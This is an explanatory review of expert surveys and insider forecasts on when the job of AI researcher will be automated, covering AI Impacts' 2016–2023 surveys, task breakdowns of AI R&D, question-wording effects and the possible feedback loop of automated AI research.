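# Expert surveys that place AI researcher among the last jobs to be automated

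## What the forecasts are about and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have answered surveys since 2016 about when machines will be able to do various jobs, including their own. Those who publish at the leading machine learning venues (conference authors) tend to expect their own job to be among the last automated. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reviewed the survey evidence and found little agreement on dates, but more agreement that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully. Many company insiders (staff and leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models) expect the same job to be among the first automated. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave odds of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The disagreement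 is odd because both groups know the work first-hand.

The order in which jobs are automated matters because automating AI research could speed up the automation of all the others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Progress accelerates for as long as r, the returns to research effort, stays above 1. If r is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would mean a tenfold pace of progress within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else got in the way. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and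 training runs that last for months could all get in the way, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. But even a weak version of the loop would make the forecast for AI researchers relevant to every other job. If they are among the last to be automated, the public will already have seen machines overtake truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, and governments will have had decades to react. If they are automated early, the first warning will come from inside a handful of companies, and other jobs may be automated sooner than past rates of progress would suggest.

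### The parts of the job

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about how they spend their days. The following example of their work is close to one of the test problems in those interviews. Language models contain a mechanism called attention, which relates each word of a text to the others and takes a lot of computation when texts are long. A researcher might choose to investigate whether a "sparse" version, which saves computation by looking at only some of the words, would do nearly as well. The researcher then designs an experiment, deciding which model to alter, what to compare it with, and how much lost quality would rule out the idea. Somebody has to write the code, get the job running on a cluster of computers, watch the training and find out why it crashed overnight. The results need interpreting, since a drop in quality may mean a bad idea or merely a bug. Finally,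 the researcher writes up the results or, more often, discusses them informally with colleagues. Owen's interviewees treated formal papers as something of an afterthought.

Researchers move back and forth between these steps. When a strange result turns up halfway through the coding, the researcher guesses at a cause and devises a small experiment to test the guess, so debugging involves a good deal of what looks like research. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for one fairly complex method.

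Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important to a project, yet these seemed to take little time of their own. Most of the working day went to engineering and debugging. An AI system could therefore take over most of a researcher's hours while the researcher still made the most consequential choices. The job would then be nearly automated when measured by hours, but not by decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the common term "research taste" for what would remain, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and at recognising a dead end.

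An AI company has more to automate than the tasks of any one researcher. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide a company's activities into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. They judge that companies have so far handed over less of the decision-making to AI than of the other two.

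The most detailed breakdown of AI research and development (R&D) comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found it far too coarse. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything an engineer does. Epoch AI's replacement has more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The "running" group, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping finished models available to users. OpenAI has since used the list to sort the work that its own researchers give to AI agents, according to its *Research acceleration*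 (2026).

### What "automated" can mean

Epoch AI also rates each task by how far current AI systems have taken it over.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
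| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

People who say that AI research "is automated", or soon will be, may mean that AI helps with the tasks, that AI does most of them while people direct the work, or that no human is needed. Anthropic describes three possible futures that differ in a similar way. In the first, progress stalls and today's tools spread. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors.

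The levels apply to tasks, and the tasks that make up a job rarely move from one level to the next together. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an AI model for mathematics and online search, rated their own work on a similar scale. They put running experiments at level 4, where AI plans and iterates within goals that people set. They put designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. An average of these ratings would not describe anyone's actual work. If "automated" means that no human is needed, the average is also irrelevant, because one indispensable task at level 2 still requires a person.

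Forecasters therefore often give dates for different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision. The company reports that in September 2026 it achieved a "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Clark's forecast is about a model that fully trains its successor. Pistillo and colleagues use a still stricter definition, counting the handover as complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions with no human involved.

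Epoch AI also notes that AI systems may not need to do every task on a list drawn from human work. For example, agents with a better way of informing one another might never write a summary memo. AI research could then run without people even though some parts of the job humans do now had never been automated.

### The survey definitions

The surveys of conference authors use a stricter and more uniform standard. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". A team of agents supervised by a researcher would not qualify, nor would a system that matches a good scientist at ten times the salary. Respondents are to ignore any part of a job in which being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror.

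Two larger milestones build on the same standard. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If an occupation is no more than the tasks that make it up, HLMI implies FAOL, though Grace and colleagues allow that this relationship is debatable. AI researcher is one of the occupations, and the things AI researchers do are among the tasks, so a respondent who accepts that jobs are made of tasks cannot consistently date the automation of AI research later than either milestone.

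All of these definitions concern feasibility. Grace and colleagues' instruction reads, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Suppose a machine could scan, pack and take payment faster than a cashier and at lower cost. A shop might still keep its cashiers for another ten years because customers like them, because the old tills still work, or because the manager distrusts the new ones. Under the surveys' definitions, the cashier's job would still have become fully automatable when such a machine could first be built.

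Insiders mostly forecast a different event from the one in the surveys. Clark's milestone, a model that trains its successor, would happen inside a particular company, and only if the company allowed it. In that respect it is harder to reach than the surveys' milestone, which requires only feasibility. It is easier in other respects, because it needs to happen only once, at one company, and the model doesn't have to beat human researchers on cost or at every part of their job. This mismatch alone could explain some of the difference between the two groups' dates, although it is hard to say how much.

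Grace and colleagues also asked about individual tasks, using a separate test of feasibility. They counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system for it in less than a year. Two of these tasks are parts of a researcher's job. One is to replicate a published machine learning study. The other is to turn a one-sentence research question into a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. Someone has already chosen that question, a step Owen's interviewees considered very important, so a machine could pass this test even if the occupation were not yet fully automatable.

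### What a 50% year is

Survey dates nearly always come in the form of a 50% year, which takes a little arithmetic to produce. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a date and a probability. A made-up respondent might give an event a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three points, using the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so in general it passes near the three points without hitting them all. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability on respondent i's curve that the event happens within t years. For n respondents the aggregate forecast is then

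F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. The averaging works on probabilities, one future year at a time; nobody averages the dates.

A 50% year is only one point on the curve, so treating it as the date on which the group expects the event ignores most of the forecast. The made-up respondent has a 50% year two decades off but still gives a one in ten chance that the event comes within five years. Anyone concerned with warning time has reason to look at the 10% year as well.

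Insiders seldom give a full probability curve over time. Clark gave only one point on such a curve, which implies only that Clark's 50% year is no later than 2028.

### Who makes the forecasts

Conference authors are the largest group and the easiest to define. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Publication was the only requirement, so respondents could work in a university or in industry, on language models or on something far removed from them. A publication is evidence that someone can do machine learning research, but not that they can forecast. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack the skills and experience that forecasting needs.

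Company insiders work with models that outsiders have not yet seen, and they can check how much of their colleagues' work those models now do. Chan and colleagues say the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Insiders also have a stake in the answer, because their employers are trying to build the systems in question, and Axios describes Anthropic as a company whose identity is tied to warning the world about AI risk.

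Some forecasters specialise in prediction itself. They include superforecasters, who are selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and researchers at organisations such as Epoch AI or METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR's research includes a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, on what might follow if AI agents sped up AI research. According to Epoch AI, the standard method in this field is to plot a trend on a graph and extend it into the future. Popular trends include the growth in computing power and METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a skilled human would need for them. Epoch AI thinks the method works surprisingly well, but also that it relies on whatever is easiest to measure. For example, it is much harder to score how well a system coordinates five projects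 at once with no clear criterion of success than how well it adjusts a small language model.

The groups partly overlap. A company researcher who publishes at one of the six venues can receive the same survey invitation as a professor, and three of Owen's eight interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Chan and colleagues, who judge that even full automation of AI research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously, include Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and several academics, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

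## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and outside collaborators surveyed conference authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These surveys are the main evidence on when conference authors expect their own job to be automated. The questions hardly changed between rounds. In each round, some respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be fully automated, and AI researcher came last every time. A few other surveys and one recent expert panel cover related questions, but none gives a date for AI researchers specifically.

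### Who answered

The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The survey took about 12 minutes and came with a financial reward. The invitation did not mention its subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to take part. 352 people (21%) responded, 82% of whom worked in universities.

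The 2022 round surveyed authors from the same two conferences, one of which had since been renamed NeurIPS. Another team was planning to survey the same people, so the two teams divided the authors at random. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about 4,271 people received an invitation and 738 responded, some only in part.

In 2023 the team added four venues, for a total of six, and wrote to nearly everyone who had published at any of them the year before. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an initial test with two random groups of 1,003 people each, only one of which was offered $50 to respond. That group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The final response rate was 15%, which Grace and colleagues consider ordinary for a mailing of that size.

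| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | May–June | June–August | October |
| Venues | 2 | 2 (half the authors) | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 with working addresses |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on occupations and FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Only a minority of respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were asked when AI research would be automated. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most respondents the question about HLMI and a smaller random group the questions about occupations. In 2016 that smaller group had 97 people, split between two versions of the question, and the count includes answers the team later discarded as invalid. The original finding that AI researchers expect their own jobs to be automated after surgeons' jobs rests on this group. The 2023 round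 had eight times as many people and is much better evidence, though it is now three years old. Katja Grace, the lead author, said in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round were due soon.

Different respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive and when the job of AI researcher would be automated, so a conflict between the two dates doesn't necessarily mean that any individual contradicted themselves.

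### What respondents had to estimate

The occupation questions in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* have the same wording as those in the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022). (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI.) Respondents read the definition of a fully automatable occupation and then filled in a grid with one row for each of the four jobs. Half of them, picked at random, answered a fixed-probabilities question, in which they estimated how many years would pass before the chance of full automation reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered a fixed-years question, in which they estimated the probability that the job would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions collect points on the same curve of probability over time, but in practice fixed-years questions produce later dates. The aggregate forecast combines the answers to both.

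After estimating when the four jobs would become fully automatable, respondents named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to do so, and estimated when that would happen. They then estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would occur.

Respondents saw only the title "AI researcher" in the grid, with no description of the job. Those who pictured someone choosing research problems would presumably give a later date than those who pictured someone debugging a training run, and the job includes both. The questionnaire did specify "present-day occupations", so the job would count as automated once AI systems took over today's tasks, even if researchers moved on to supervising them. This wording also means that respondents in each round were considering a slightly different job, because AI researchers wrote all their code by hand in 2016 and many had a language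 model to help by October 2023.

### The dates

The table gives the years in which the aggregate forecasts reach a 50% probability. Grace and colleagues charted the four jobs for the 2022 and 2023 rounds without printing the numbers, so for those two rounds the table shows only how the job dates compare with other rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | later than in 2016 | later than in 2016, earlier than in 2022 |
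| Retail salesperson | 2031 | later than in 2016 | later than in 2016, earlier than in 2022 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | later than in 2016 | later than in 2016, earlier than in 2022 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | on the chart only | about 25 years earlier than in 2022 |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2016 estimate for AI researcher is a range because Grace and colleagues printed that year's figure only by the region where respondents had taken their first degree. It was 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. A single figure for the three regions together must lie between 80 and 124 years, because an average of several curves can't reach 50% before the earliest of them does or after the latest. Respondents from elsewhere were few and could shift the result only a little. The pooled date can therefore safely be put around the turn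 of the next century or somewhat later, but a more exact date has to come from the chart.

In the 2023 round, the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037, both much earlier than the years forecast for a 50% chance.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also reports plain medians, the middle answers when all responses are ranked, which are easier to interpret. The next table shows these medians, in years from 2016, for respondents who answered fixed-probabilities questions.

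| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| The job respondents named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |

On this measure, the chance that the job of AI researcher is fully automated reaches 50% in 2066, decades before the aggregate date. The aggregate is later because it includes the fixed-years answers and gives weight to the most sceptical respondents. Among respondents to the fixed-years questions, the median chance of full automation was 0% within ten years, 1% within twenty and 10% within fifty.

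Even in the set of medians with earlier dates, these respondents' forecasts are much later than those of today's company insiders. The typical conference author in 2016 gave a 10% chance by 2041. Clark's forecast of 60% or more by the end of 2028 was made ten years later and concerns a different event, but no plausible adjustment for the difference in definition would bring the two forecasts close together.

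### What "among the last" means

AI researcher ranked last among four jobs chosen by AI Impacts. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to master two of the others, truck driver and retail salesperson, within about fifteen years, so ranking after those is not very notable. Surgeon is a tougher comparison, and respondents still placed AI researcher much later. But the list did not include nurse, judge, plumber, primary school teacher or novelist, so the ranking can't show where AI researcher would fall among occupations in general.

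The table of medians suggests that the typical respondent expected AI research to be automated fairly late, but well before some other work. When respondents could pick any occupation as an example of the very last to be automated, the median wait was 100 years, twice as long as for AI researcher. The 10% year was also twice as far off.

Forecasts for FAOL show a similar pattern, with some inconsistencies. Respondents educated in Europe put AI researcher 51 years before FAOL, and those educated in North America put it 45 years before. Respondents educated in Asia put AI researcher at 109 years and FAOL at 104, which is logically impossible, though a five-year reversal in a group of perhaps thirty people may be noise. The plain medians contain a similar error. The job that respondents themselves named as among the last has a 50% date ten years after FAOL. Respondents evidently did not check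 their answers for consistency, which is a reason to trust the rough order of the dates more than the dates themselves.

In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecasts for 32 individual tasks ranged from 3 years, for playing Angry Birds better than the best humans, to 43 years, for proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The forecast for AI researcher was decades later than all of them, though on the plain medians it tied with theorem-proving at 50 years. People misread this comparison more often than any other, and AI Impacts warns against concluding from it that respondents thought machine learning research was harder than mathematics. If the survey had included the occupation "math researcher", respondents would have had to date it later than the task of doing mathematical research, because the occupation includes that task and others. The standards also differ, because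 only the occupation questions require machines to be cheaper than people.

In 2023, AI Impacts made the comparison fairer by adding tasks from machine learning to its list, so that respondents judged research under the same rules as other tasks. Each respondent got a random four of the 39 tasks, so the estimates for any two tasks came mostly from different people. Grace and colleagues report the following waits for the tasks expected to take longest.

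| Task, with no human help after the instructions | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 |
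| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |

Writing a good machine learning paper from a one-sentence question came third from last, followed only by two kinds of mathematical discovery. This considerably strengthens the survey result, because conference authors put AI research late even when they are asked about tasks rather than occupations, and when the other tasks include folding laundry, writing a bestseller and running a five-kilometre race in a robot body. But the date is 2042, far earlier than any of the 50% dates for AI researcher in 2016. The same respondents also gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could do one modest part of the job without help, which is downloading an existing language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose).

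In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, at least 35 years before the date for AI researcher in any of the three regions, even though HLMI includes the tasks of an AI researcher. In 2023, conference authors who were asked about all tasks at once gave a 50% chance by 2047. "Among the last" therefore describes the order of a few jobs and tasks within one kind of question, and doesn't commit the respondents to any particular decade.

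### The jobs that respondents named themselves

The write-in question avoids the problem of the short list because respondents could name any occupation they thought would be automated last. In 2023 Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O*NET's broad job families. These were the five most common.

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 |
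| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 |

The top category, "Computer and Mathematical", includes AI researchers, but this is not strong confirmation because the category also covers programmers, statisticians, mathematicians and database administrators, and the published counts don't separate them. Even if all 91 answers had been "AI researcher", that would be about one in eight of the 774 people in the group. Respondents had also filled in a row about AI researchers just before the write-in question, which may have prompted them to name that job.

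The answers show a preference for scientific and technical work in general. The two largest families account for 168 of the 312 answers in the table, and nearly all the respondents do that kind of work for a living. No family of manual trades made the top five, although electrical wiring was among the tasks forecast to take longest to automate. A survey of electricians might well have produced a different list. Still, doctors, managers and artists received 144 answers between them, so many machine learning researchers evidently expect an occupation other than their own to be automated last.

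The dates for these self-chosen jobs come from the same block of questions. They are the surveys' closest equivalent to a forecast of which work will outlast AI research. Unfortunately, the published tables don't break the dates down by job family, even though respondents who named "mathematician" presumably had very different obstacles in mind from those who named "priest".

### How the dates have moved

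The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts summarised the change for AI researcher as a quarter of a century.

Grace and colleagues also tested the shifts statistically, using respondents who had answered fixed-probabilities questions. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers, so that a few answers like "ten thousand years" can't dominate the result.

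| | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| The job respondents named as among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The forecast date for AI researcher moved by far the most of the four named jobs, partly because it was further away to begin with. A respondent who thinks progress has sped up by half will take a few years off a near date and several decades off a distant one. The aggregate forecasts for HLMI and FAOL fit this pattern well. The wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both cuts of roughly a third.

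Distance doesn't explain the longer trend, however. Respondents in 2023 expected truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons to be automated later than respondents in 2016 did, and AI researchers earlier. They still ranked AI researcher last, but by a smaller margin, as truck driving and retail sales turned out harder to automate than the 2016 respondents expected and research came to look easier.

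Changes in who took part probably explain little of this. The 2023 round included four new venues, but Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at the original two, 58% of respondents, gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. A more worrying possibility is that forecasts of distant dates shift too much with the news. If a forecast for the end of the century can move by twenty-five years in little more than one year, neither the earlier date nor the later one can have rested on a firm estimate of how hard the job is.

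### What respondents expect once machines do the research

The surveys also included a question on the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate and could be more than ten times as fast within five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance" in all three rounds. Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 29% rated it likely or quite likely, 24% about even, and 47% unlikely or quite unlikely.

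An even chance of a tenfold acceleration soon after machines take over research is hard to reconcile with the job dates. In the 2016 figures for Europe and North America, AI researchers are automated about half a century before the last human job. Given those odds of acceleration, one would expect a much shorter gap.

These answers may be compatible. The argument is about all research and development, and machines might do AI research long before they run wet laboratories or clinical trials. Some jobs may also depend on things that faster research doesn't supply. And the difference between two 50% years isn't a gap that any respondent had in mind. But the simplest explanation is that few respondents had considered the two questions together. The questions were in separate parts of the survey, each given to a random subset, and in 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given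 "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. If so, the late date for FAOL does not reflect a considered view that automated AI research would leave other jobs untouched for decades.

### Other surveys of experts

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, polled 849 people in early 2017, including AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the median date for a 50% chance of a computer that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. These dates are for professions in general, though Walsh also asked whether particular occupations were at risk of automation.

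Grace and colleagues concluded that expert opinion does not depend much on which experts are asked, because Walsh's results matched the comparable median for HLMI among their own respondents, 2057. But Walsh asked about a much easier milestone. Machines should match a typical worker in most professions years before they can beat every worker at every task for less money. The similar dates may mean that experts have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and give it however the question defines the term. If so, questions of this kind are unlikely to produce a precise date for one occupation.

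In 2019 a group that included two members of the 2016 team ran another survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The group contacted 2,652 people, and 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2019 respondents expected many AI milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The group reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts does not treat most of the results as directly comparable with its own. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed AI practitioners in 2018 about extreme labour displacement. Both surveys cover broad capabilities or the labour market as a whole, and neither gives a date for the automation of AI researchers.

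Forecasters outside the conferences have tended to give dates close to the HLMI answers, or earlier. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined milestone that roughly means AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043. The median on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. None of the AGI forecasts on their list is close to the FAOL date of 2116. The late date for AI researcher, which is the best-known forecast for the automation of AI research, comes from the same short run of questions as FAOL. It could still be right, but the answers to those questions agree less with the other forecasts than any other part of the survey does.

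### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The newest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from subject experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

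Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Without that assumption, panellists who thought it might take longer would have given later dates. The two groups' dates differ by only three years, although superforecasters have a record of good predictions and no special knowledge of AI, while the experts usually know the field but lack a forecasting record. This suggests that neither forecasting skill nor knowledge of AI shifts the estimate strongly in one direction, but it could equally mean that both groups had read the same things.

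The panel's milestone excludes physical work such as surgery, wiring and driving, which removes one obvious reason for a late date. The panel's date is still within three years of 2047, the year conference authors gave in 2023 for HLMI, which includes physical work. But the panel sets a higher standard for performance, since a system has to beat someone better than 90% of the profession.

AI research is mainly non-physical, so the milestone covers it, and a panellist can't consistently expect AI to overtake leading AI researchers later than the date given for the whole set. This makes 2050 a rough upper limit for AI researcher, well before any of the 50% dates for that occupation in 2016. The date doesn't show the order in which AI would overtake occupations, because the word "every" ties it to the last one. A panellist who expects AI to outdo the best AI researchers in 2028 and the best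 diplomats in 2050 would give the same answer as one who expects AI researchers to be last, in 2050.

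## How question wording and averaging move the dates

In every round of its survey, AI Impacts worded the question for each date in more than one way and randomly assigned each respondent one version. Respondents who saw different versions should hold much the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Two of these gaps affect how to read the late date for AI researcher. Respondents give much later dates for occupations than for tasks, and later dates when the question supplies years and asks for probabilities than when it does the reverse.

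### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about occupations, but the two milestones mean nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three rounds. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, each respondent saw one of the two versions on the first page, so no earlier question can have caused the difference.

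The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are much closer together than the 50% dates, though the gap is about as large in proportion. Counting from 2023, thinking about occupations lengthened the wait for a 10% chance from 4 years to 14, and the wait for a 50% chance from 24 years to 93. Both waits became roughly three and a half to four times as long.

Loosening the definition had far less effect. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave a 50% chance that machines would do "almost all economically relevant tasks" by 2060. Respondents in 2016 and 2022, asked about every task, gave the same chance by 2061 and 2060. Conference authors apparently react strongly to the word "occupation" and hardly at all to the difference between "every" and "almost all".

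Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. They suggest several explanations, but other answers in the surveys count against some of them.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about occupations could allow for war or economic collapse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that, with the original method of averaging, the chance of FAOL by 2051 is 20%. The chance of HLMI has passed 50% by then. Disruption alone could reduce 50% to 20% only if respondents thought it had at least a 60% chance of halting progress by then, which would be very pessimistic.

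Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task". This can't be the whole explanation, because AI researcher is a desk job and they gave it a late date too. They also didn't consider physical tasks especially distant, since they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years.

Some respondents may have estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. That instruction appears in the 2022 questionnaire's definition and again in the question asking for an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. But people skip instructions, and it is easier to ignore adoption when judging a task than when judging a job somebody holds.

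The order of the questions may also have pushed the FAOL dates later. Respondents reached FAOL only after they had dated four jobs and named one that would be especially hard to automate, so they had a difficult case fresh in mind. But AI researcher was in the first grid, and respondents already placed it later than HLMI. In the 2016 medians from AI Impacts, respondents to the fixed-probabilities version put AI researcher at 50 years and HLMI at 40. In the fixed-years version, they gave AI researcher a 1% chance within twenty years and HLMI a 10% chance. Part of the gap was therefore there before anyone had named a last occupation.

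Finally, respondents may believe that a job involves more than its tasks. A researcher, for example, also has to decide which task to do next and take responsibility for the result. If so, HLMI would not imply FAOL, and the two dates would be compatible. But deciding what to do next also looks like a task, and the HLMI definition covers every task.

The existing data can't show which of these explanations is right, but a future survey could test them by changing one feature at a time for a random half of its respondents.

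| Possible cause | Change to the survey | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disruption | Add the no-disruption assumption to the FAOL question | FAOL moves much closer to HLMI |
| Physical work | Limit both questions to work done at a computer | The gap nearly closes |
| Adoption | Ask for separate dates for feasibility and for actual replacement | The feasibility date for FAOL moves close to HLMI |
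| Question order | Put FAOL first, before any particular job | FAOL becomes much earlier |
| Jobs are more than tasks | Put both questions to the same people and point out any conflict | Respondents keep both dates and defend them |

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% date of 2073. Pooling helps by preventing readers from picking whichever date they like. Among the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found six that reported only the HLMI date and one that reported both. But pooling makes sense only if neither wording is clearly worse. If many respondents misread the occupation question, its answers still get half the weight in the pooled date.

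### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The second experiment compares fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for years, with fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities. A perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. Conference authors don't, as the waits for a 50% chance of HLMI show. The 2022 figures come from Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

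| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities questions | 29 | 17 |
| Fixed-years questions | 46 | 34 |
| Both together | 37 | 24 |

The form of the question moved the date by 17 years in each round, more than the 13 years the combined date moved between the two rounds.

The effect is just as visible in the raw answers. In 2023 the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years. The median answers to the fixed-years version were a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

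For occupations, the size of the effect depends on how far away the job's automation seems. The next table compares the two question forms in 2016, using AI Impacts' plain medians.

| | Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
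| AI researcher | 50 | 0%, 1%, 10% |

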